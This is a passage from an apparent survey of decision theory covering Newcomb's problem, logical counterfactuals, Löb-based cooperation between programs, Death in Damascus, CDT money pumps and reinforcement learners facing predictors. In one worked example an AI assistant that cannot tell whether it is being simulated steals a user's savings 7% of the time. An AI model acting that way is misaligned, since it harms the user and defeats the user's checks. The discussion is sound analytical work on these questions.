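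Now suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the $10 pays 10, the most it could get. A proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to record 10 and take the $10, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, looking first for the highest possible payoff from every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice in every simple world. He regards this as a version of playing chicken, because the agent again would take any option that it proved it wouldn't take.

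Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that works this way. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and picks the first policy that provably leads to one. This works when a program evaluates its own choice, but it can fail when the program evaluates another program's choice. Suppose High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1, and consider a program whose entire code is "choose Low". It provably doesn't choose Med, so "if it chose Med, it would get 3" has a proof, and the procedure may name Med as the program's best option. A satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals should give the right answer about other programs too. The procedure is also of little use when outcomes depend on chance, because there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular outcome.

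An agent that evaluates only itself can still go wrong. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. We believe the axioms are consistent, so the agent should cross. But suppose there were a proof that crossing leads to disaster. The agent would then cross against its own proof only if its axioms were inconsistent, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge. So if there were a proof that crossing leads to disaster, crossing would lead to disaster, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore stays put, even if it plays chicken.

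### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and the extent of its computing power. But the agent can simulate the predictor completely.

The agent runs that simulation and learns the forecast. It is then certain what the opaque box contains, even when it supposes a different choice, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee, without running the agent, that the agent will work out the forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler program that predictably took one box would have got $1,000,000.

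We can make this precise with two formal systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true. In each version below, the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

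| Predictor searches | Agent searches | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to some length | Takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to some length | All proofs in PA | Takes both and gets $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search ends, so a proof in PA can trace it step by step and establish what the agent chooses. The agent can prove this in ZFC, along with the fact that PA proves only truths, so it can prove that the opaque box is full if and only if it takes one box. It won't find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, because it would then take both boxes, the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false. So it goes on to the next payoff, proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

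In the second version, the predictor's search ends, and the agent can follow it. If the box is full, the agent proves this and concludes that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff. It takes both boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

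Extra computing power hurts the agent because it lets the agent learn the forecast before comparing its options. Reducing that power wouldn't be enough to fix this, since the agent must also be able to prove that the forecast matches its choice. In the second version it can't, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. One could argue that an agent with no reason to trust the predictor's axioms is right to take both boxes, and a causal theorist would recommend taking both in any case. But the agent's reasoning is still one-sided, because it proves that one-boxing would pay nothing without considering that a program that took one box would have faced a different forecast.

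Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar result in a game that Slepnev invented. A person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the program can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would get it nothing. The program gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though the program is the better predictor.

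To do better against the weaker predictor, an updateless agent would have to choose its policy while ignoring the result of its own calculation, as it ignores the digit of π in counterfactual mugging. This is called *logical updatelessness*, and Demski and Garrabrant list it as an open problem. The agent needs to do some mathematics to choose well, but if it does all of it before choosing, it will know the forecast. Nobody has found a principled point at which it should stop calculating and choose a policy.

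### Setting aside knowledge of one's own code

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that the agent should erase some of what it knows about itself. An agent that knows everything about itself and its surroundings has no decision to make, because only one choice is consistent with what it knows. After the erasure, several complete and consistent descriptions of the world remain, and the agent can choose the best of these without supposing anything contradictory.

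In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. It expects 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest at p = 0, so it takes the $10. It doesn't need to remember that it wants as much money as possible, a fact it could have used to deduce its choice. Chris_Leong regards playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten that fact without forgetting it.

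With the transparent boxes and an infallible predictor, the agent also has to erase the fact that the large box is full, because knowing this would let it deduce that it will take one box. That leaves two descriptions, one in which the agent finds the large box full and gets $1,000,000, and one in which it finds the box empty and gets $1,000.

Knowing how much to erase is harder when the agent has further choices to make. In one of Chris_Leong's examples, an agent that takes one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent that takes both can then choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it wants money, it can't tell what it would choose next, so one-boxing no longer has a definite value. Chris_Leong proposes comparing complete policies instead. The best one-boxing policy yields $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy yields $10,001,000, so the agent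 should take both boxes.

The account is informal, as Chris_Leong acknowledges, and its recommendation depends heavily on what the agent erases. Suppose a program is playing against its twin. If it erases its knowledge of its own code but remembers its twin's, it can work out what the twin will do and will then defect. If it erases its knowledge of both but remembers that they are the same, it will cooperate. Similarly, the agent that simulates its predictor will take both boxes if it erases its own choice and keeps the forecast. So the agent has to know what depends on its choice before it can know what to erase, but a theory of logical counterfactuals was supposed to provide that knowledge.

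Chris_Leong's partial answer is that these links depend on what the agent knows. Suppose two people must each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that both will choose A. It could truthfully tell one of them either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". In the first case, she should treat the other's choice as settled. In the second, she should treat it as varying with her own. This explains why she might reason differently in the two cases, but an agent that has simulated its predictor could know both the forecast and that the forecast matches its choice. It would still need a reason to set one of these facts aside.

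Someone outside the problem can avoid these difficulties by swapping in a different program and seeing what it earns. Benson-Tilsen notes that his agents could evaluate their options in the same way, but he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction. Demski and Garrabrant say that if we can swap programs in and out, we have already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the problem.

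Functional decision theory's diagrams leave much of the same problem unsolved. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* acknowledges that nobody has a general method for drawing them. Even an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise is hard to diagram unless we are told how it works.

### Cooperating by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each can read the other's code before it chooses. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Moshe Tennenholtz later called this arrangement a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But two such programs will defect against each other if they are merely written in different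 styles. If each program instead simulated the other, neither would finish, because each simulation would contain another simulation.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only truths, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, it might seem that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". From their code,

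□A → B and □B → A

A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so

□(A & B) → (A & B)

By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof, and both FairBots find it. They cooperate because a FairBot defects only when it can't find a proof that the other will cooperate. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. It needs an extra axiom for the second proof, that arithmetic is consistent, because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when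 it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate, and arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave, towards them and towards certain simpler programs, so it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. Modal agents can cooperate without being copies of one another, which avoids some of the difficulty about what counts as the same program. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, and shows that agents with these limits can cooperate too.

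FairBot never calculates what it would get by defecting. It follows a rule that its programmer had good reasons to choose, so we can't learn from its success how a program should compare its own options. Barasz and colleagues also find no modal agent that is best in general. For any two that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. In games with several ways to cooperate, the natural successors of FairBot and PrudentBot reduce the problem to bargaining but don't specify how to settle it.

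### Paying to simulate another player

Newcomb's predictor always makes a forecast and always responds to it in the same way. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) instead make the predictor a player with its own interests, who can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other player will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble cooperates, each gains $25,000. If it defects, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice declines and neither gains anything.

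Now suppose that for $7,000 Alice can simulate the assistant, which can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would have no reason to pay. In the new equilibrium she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. If she trusts it blindly, she expects

0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250

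If she simulates, she avoids the loss but pays the fee, so she also expects $16,250 (0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000). Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects. Both do better than if she walked away, but there is still an equilibrium in which she walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the payoffs, that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. But simulation can never help the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in some other games it can hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, but one would then have to protect her share with a password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she refuses to start the business.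 In general, deciding whether simulation would help is computationally hard.

In Newcomb's problem, only one player can simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), AI agents can instead jointly simulate their situation, and the simulated agents can run simulations of their own. The paper proves that this interaction is equivalent to playing the original game infinitely many times, with later rounds counting for less. Agents that meet only once can therefore cooperate in the ways that repeated play makes possible.

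## Agents that randomise or learn

When the agent is a deterministic program, the predictor only has to forecast its act. If the agent can toss a coin, the predictor might forecast how the coin will land, or only how likely she is to do each thing. A predictor that forecasts only the probabilities can get them exactly right and still be wrong about what she does. Randomising gained the participant eight cents against Neal's three simulations, but in the problem below it can save her life.

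### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper brought an old story into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city they are in.

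Soares and Levinstein put numbers on the choice. The agent's life is worth $1,000 to her, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are always right. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

So she should flee. But once she is 90% confident that she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo. Staying is then worth $900 and fleeing $99, so she should stay. Whichever advice she accepts, accepting it gives her a reason to do the opposite. EDT's advice doesn't change in this way. Under EDT, she expects to die whichever city she chooses, so, as the wiki entry *Death in Damascus* explains, she should choose the more comfortable place to spend her last day. Here she should stay, because staying saves her a dollar.

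Neither city is ratifiable, because each stops looking best once the agent is sure she will choose it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because the extra $1,000 is worth taking however sure she is that the opaque box is empty. Mixing the two cities can be ratifiable too. Suppose fleeing is free, she stays with probability p, and Death knows p but not how her coin will land. If he goes to Damascus with probability p, she survives with probability

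p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2, where she lives half the time. Once she is sure that she will toss a fair coin, the two cities look equally good, so she has no reason to change her mind.

Randomising works only if Death can't foresee the toss. Soares and Levinstein consider a coin that looks random to the agent but not to Death. With the $1 fare, she stays with probability 0.5005, where staying and fleeing have the same expected value, and she dies either way.

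Causal theorists have also asked what an agent should do if she has no coin. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better, then recalculates, until both options look equally good. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) compares three views of how this point bears on her choice. Frank Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be at that point when she decides. James Joyce says she must use all the free evidence from her own deliberation, which will bring her there, and may then pick either option. Armendt thinks CDT's advice is also correct at every earlier moment, given her beliefs at that moment, so she can stop sooner if more thinking isn't worth the effort. He offers "just pick" as a rule of thumb that all three can accept.

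Armendt uses this to answer Andy Egan, who objected that CDT recommends acts the agent confidently expects to turn out badly. In Egan's version of the assassin's problem, the assassin at first thinks she lacks the lesion, so CDT recommends shooting, but her inclination to shoot is evidence that she has it. Armendt replies that CDT no longer recommends shooting once she believes she has the lesion, so Egan is combining a recommendation based on her earlier beliefs with the beliefs she holds later. The reply to Egan is fair, but "just pick" is poor advice for an agent whose choice Death can foresee.

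Arif Ahmed exploits that weakness in his version of the problem. For a small fee, a merchant will let the agent choose her city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, which gives her an even chance of living. But if she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, CDT values going to either one as highly as tossing the coin before the fee is counted, so she turns the merchant down. *Dicing with death* replies that she can't settle on either city, so her deliberation can only end with her exactly undecided between them and certain not to toss the coin. Something other than deliberation must then break the tie. If Death can't foresee the result, her choice is already unpredictable without the coin. If Death can foresee it, then as Schwarz points out, it is no longer plausible to value her indecision like a fair coin toss. In that case she should pay the merchant, but CDT has given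 her no reason to.

### A seller with two boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a CDT agent accepts at a loss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he knows all of this.

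Whichever box he buys, there is a 25% chance that it contains the money, so on average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He could have bought nothing and lost nothing, which is what EDT recommends.

CDT uses his beliefs about the boxes from before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy the first box, and p₂ his probability that she expected him to buy the second. These can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. A box is empty only if she expected him to buy it, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. CDT values buying that box at no less than

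0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is worth only 75 cents.

Followers of CDT also end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, but there they can reply that the predictor never offered them the million. That reply is partly right here too, since people who decline the offer usually turn down two full boxes. But the buyer could have kept his dollar, and anyone who can predict him has a reason to repeat the offer.

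Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story so that the buyer's loss is guaranteed. The seller predicts his choice on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer, who on Monday sees his Tuesday choice as an outside observer would, expects it to cost him 25 cents. If he follows CDT, he therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

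#### Replies for the causal theorist

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which answers the objection that she couldn't predict a real follower of CDT. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, and she makes 5.5 cents per sale on average. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program is completely predictable to a seller who has read its code.

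The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, and gain 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require him to toss it, since it never rates the toss above both boxes. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. The toss would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a buyer who follows CDT would not toss the coin. He would buy a box and lose money as before.

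In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz (2021) denies that CDT recommends buying. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must look best at the time of choice. If the buyer is about to take the first box, the second looks better, and if he is about to decline, both boxes look full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT.

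If the seller can foresee what the buyer will do, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz suggests that declining is still intuitively better than buying, or else that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. The first suggestion gives the right answer, but CDT doesn't supply a reason for it, because a buyer who is sure he will decline expects $3 in each box. The second gives him no advice about a plainly bad offer.

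In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes once the predictor has examined the agent, because the agent can no longer influence the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer could therefore save the 20 cents by following on Tuesday whatever plan looked best on Monday. But following an earlier plan doesn't help him if the seller offers him the boxes only once, with no Monday decision. It would also make the advice about Newcomb's problem depend on trivial facts, such as whether the agent had made a decision about eating a peppermint the day before the predictor examined her.

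A more promising reply changes how the buyer handles uncertainty. Suppose that, instead of assigning a single probability to each box being full, he considers two sets of probabilities, one on which the first box has a 25% chance of being full and one on which the second does. He then judges each option by whichever set is worse for it. Buying either box is then worth −$0.25, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every set of probabilities. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, similarly appeals to risk aversion in the Frustrater, a related problem with a safe third option, but he acknowledges that this can't explain all of CDT's problems. Judging by the worst case also makes people turn down many good bets.

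### Learning by trial and error

So far the agent has known how the predictor works. A reinforcement learning program has to try actions to find out which are rewarded, and it adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomb-like decision process*, in which both can also depend on the learner's policy. The reward function has the form R(s, a, s′, π), where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy.

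In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability q with which the learner one-boxes. A full box adds 10 to the reward, and taking both boxes adds 5. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10q

Two-boxing: 10q + 5

The whole policy: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

Two-boxing is 5 better whatever q is, but the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. Always two-boxing earns 5.

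Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate each action's reward, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. They prove that any policy such a learner settles on is ratifiable, assuming that the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate for that policy. If another action did better under that policy, the learner would eventually rate it higher and switch. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can therefore settle only on two-boxing, so it earns half of what it could.

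A learner that stops exploring can avoid this. It might one-box forever because it never learns that two-boxing pays more, and it would earn 5 more per round as a result.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps, but the learner might never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that takes its highest-rated action nearly all the time never mixes evenly, so if it keeps exploring, its policy never settles. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even a learner that can mix moves away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close.

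Their experiments show both kinds of result. In one, they changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo paid 5 instead of 0, while escaping him still paid 10. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability p, the two cities pay on average:

Aleppo: 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

Damascus: 10p

These are equal at p = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. The learner began by choosing almost at random, then gradually favoured the better-looking action more strongly. Bell and colleagues varied the speed of this shift and ran the learner at least 20,000 times at each speed. It reliably found the two-thirds mixture if the shift was slow enough.

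In another experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the same probabilities as it did. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The learner's policy kept cycling in every run the researchers plotted, and they conjecture that it never settles. Settling wouldn't help it much, because the only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock would draw every game, for an average of 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock.

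These results depend on the predictor responding to probabilities. Bell and colleagues note that if it instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, so that the learner can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. If the predictor is accurate enough, one-boxing pays more on average, and the learner would learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had earlier found in experiments that standard learners facing Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility. So the same learning rule can lead to taking one box or both, depending on what the predictor forecasts.

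### The infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies instead of estimating the value of each action. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it keeps them as a set. It then judges each policy by the hypothesis that is worst for it:

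V(π) = the lowest expected reward from π under any hypothesis in the set

and chooses the policy with the highest V. For example, if one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, it pulls the second, because 0.4 is better than 0.3. This is the same kind of caution that made the buyer refuse both boxes.

In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxed with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α read p and forecast one-boxing with probability

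p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing with probability p, and one with α = 0.5 guesses at random. The agent's expected winnings are $10 times this probability, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes:

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The last term is positive when α is above 0.55, so the best policy is always to one-box above that value and always to two-box below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. Aryal and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and found that the agent chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward at each accuracy.

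They had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they say, "there is nothing to be learned". The worst-case rule made no difference either, because with only one hypothesis the worst case is the expected value. The agent one-boxed because it compared policies using a formula in which the forecast depends on p. An agent without the worst-case rule would have done equally well with the same formula, and EDT also switches to one box at 0.55 with these prizes. The test shows that the program works, but gives no evidence that worst-case reasoning helps in Newcomb's problem.

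The rule would matter if the agent knew only that α was somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing could then earn as little as $5 on average, if the predictor is guessing, and always two-boxing as little as $1, if it is perfect. The agent could guarantee a higher average by one-boxing half the time, which would earn $5.50 at any accuracy. If the predictor is perfect, though, that is much less than the $10 the agent would have earned by always one-boxing.

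Aryal and colleagues measured a similar shortfall in another experiment, where the lever with the higher reward of the two was sometimes a trap that could lose 1,000. When the trap was nearly always present, the cautious agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly assigned it a low probability. When the trap was rare, the cautious agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that assigned it the correct probability.

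### What a learner's data can show

If nobody tells the learner how the predictor works, its own records may not reveal it. Suppose it has always one-boxed with probability 0.6 in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, and has found the box full 60% of the time after either choice. Two different predictors would produce these records:

| | Always one-boxing would earn | Always two-boxing would earn |
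| --- | --- | --- |
| It fills the box 60% of the time whatever the policy | 6 | 11 |
| It fills the box with the learner's own probability of one-boxing | 10 | 5 |

The learner could never find out which predictor it faces by playing more rounds with the same policy. Trying both actions is a randomised trial of *acts*, so the learner would find out only that two-boxing pays 5 more while the policy stays the same.

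Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving will probably do better in this trial. But if all such cars were known to be careful, other drivers might start cutting them off. The trial can't reveal this, because no driver in it is responding to a known policy of careful driving.

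To find out, the learner has to change its policy and give the predictor time to respond. If it raises its probability of one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second predictor in the table adjusts, its average reward rises from 7.5 to 8. Within each period, two-boxing still earns 5 more on average than one-boxing, so only comparing the periods shows that one-boxing more often raises the average reward. The learner should also time its changes at random, in case something else changes the predictor's behaviour at the same moment.

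*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) turns comparisons of this kind into a method. Earlier methods repeatedly retrained a policy on data from the environment that the previous policy had produced. They aimed for a policy that is best in the environment it brings about. Such a policy is much like a ratifiable one, and it too can fall short of the best policy. Chen and Huang's method instead estimates how total reward changes when the policy changes slightly and the environment reacts. They prove that it approaches the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment reacts smoothly and each state comes up often enough. They also add a bonus for randomness to the reward, and this bonus has to be large compared with the environment's reaction. The method finds the best policy for the reward with the bonus included,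 which may randomise more than would be best for the original reward.

Small experiments do not help against a predictor that reacts suddenly, like the demon that poisons the wine if there is any chance the agent will drink it. They are also impossible if the predictor made its only forecast before the learner began. The contents of the box then stay the same however the learner varies its policy, and it will correctly learn from its data that two-boxing pays more.

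Repetition can also change the problem. Neal thinks a valid Newcomb problem probably requires that nobody take part more than once, since only the money from a single episode is supposed to matter. If the predictor studies the learner's past choices, one-boxing now makes the predictor more likely to fill the box in later rounds, and CDT can recommend one-boxing for that reason. A learner can discover this effect from its records, but it still can't tell from them whether it should take one box in the final round, when there are no later forecasts to affect.
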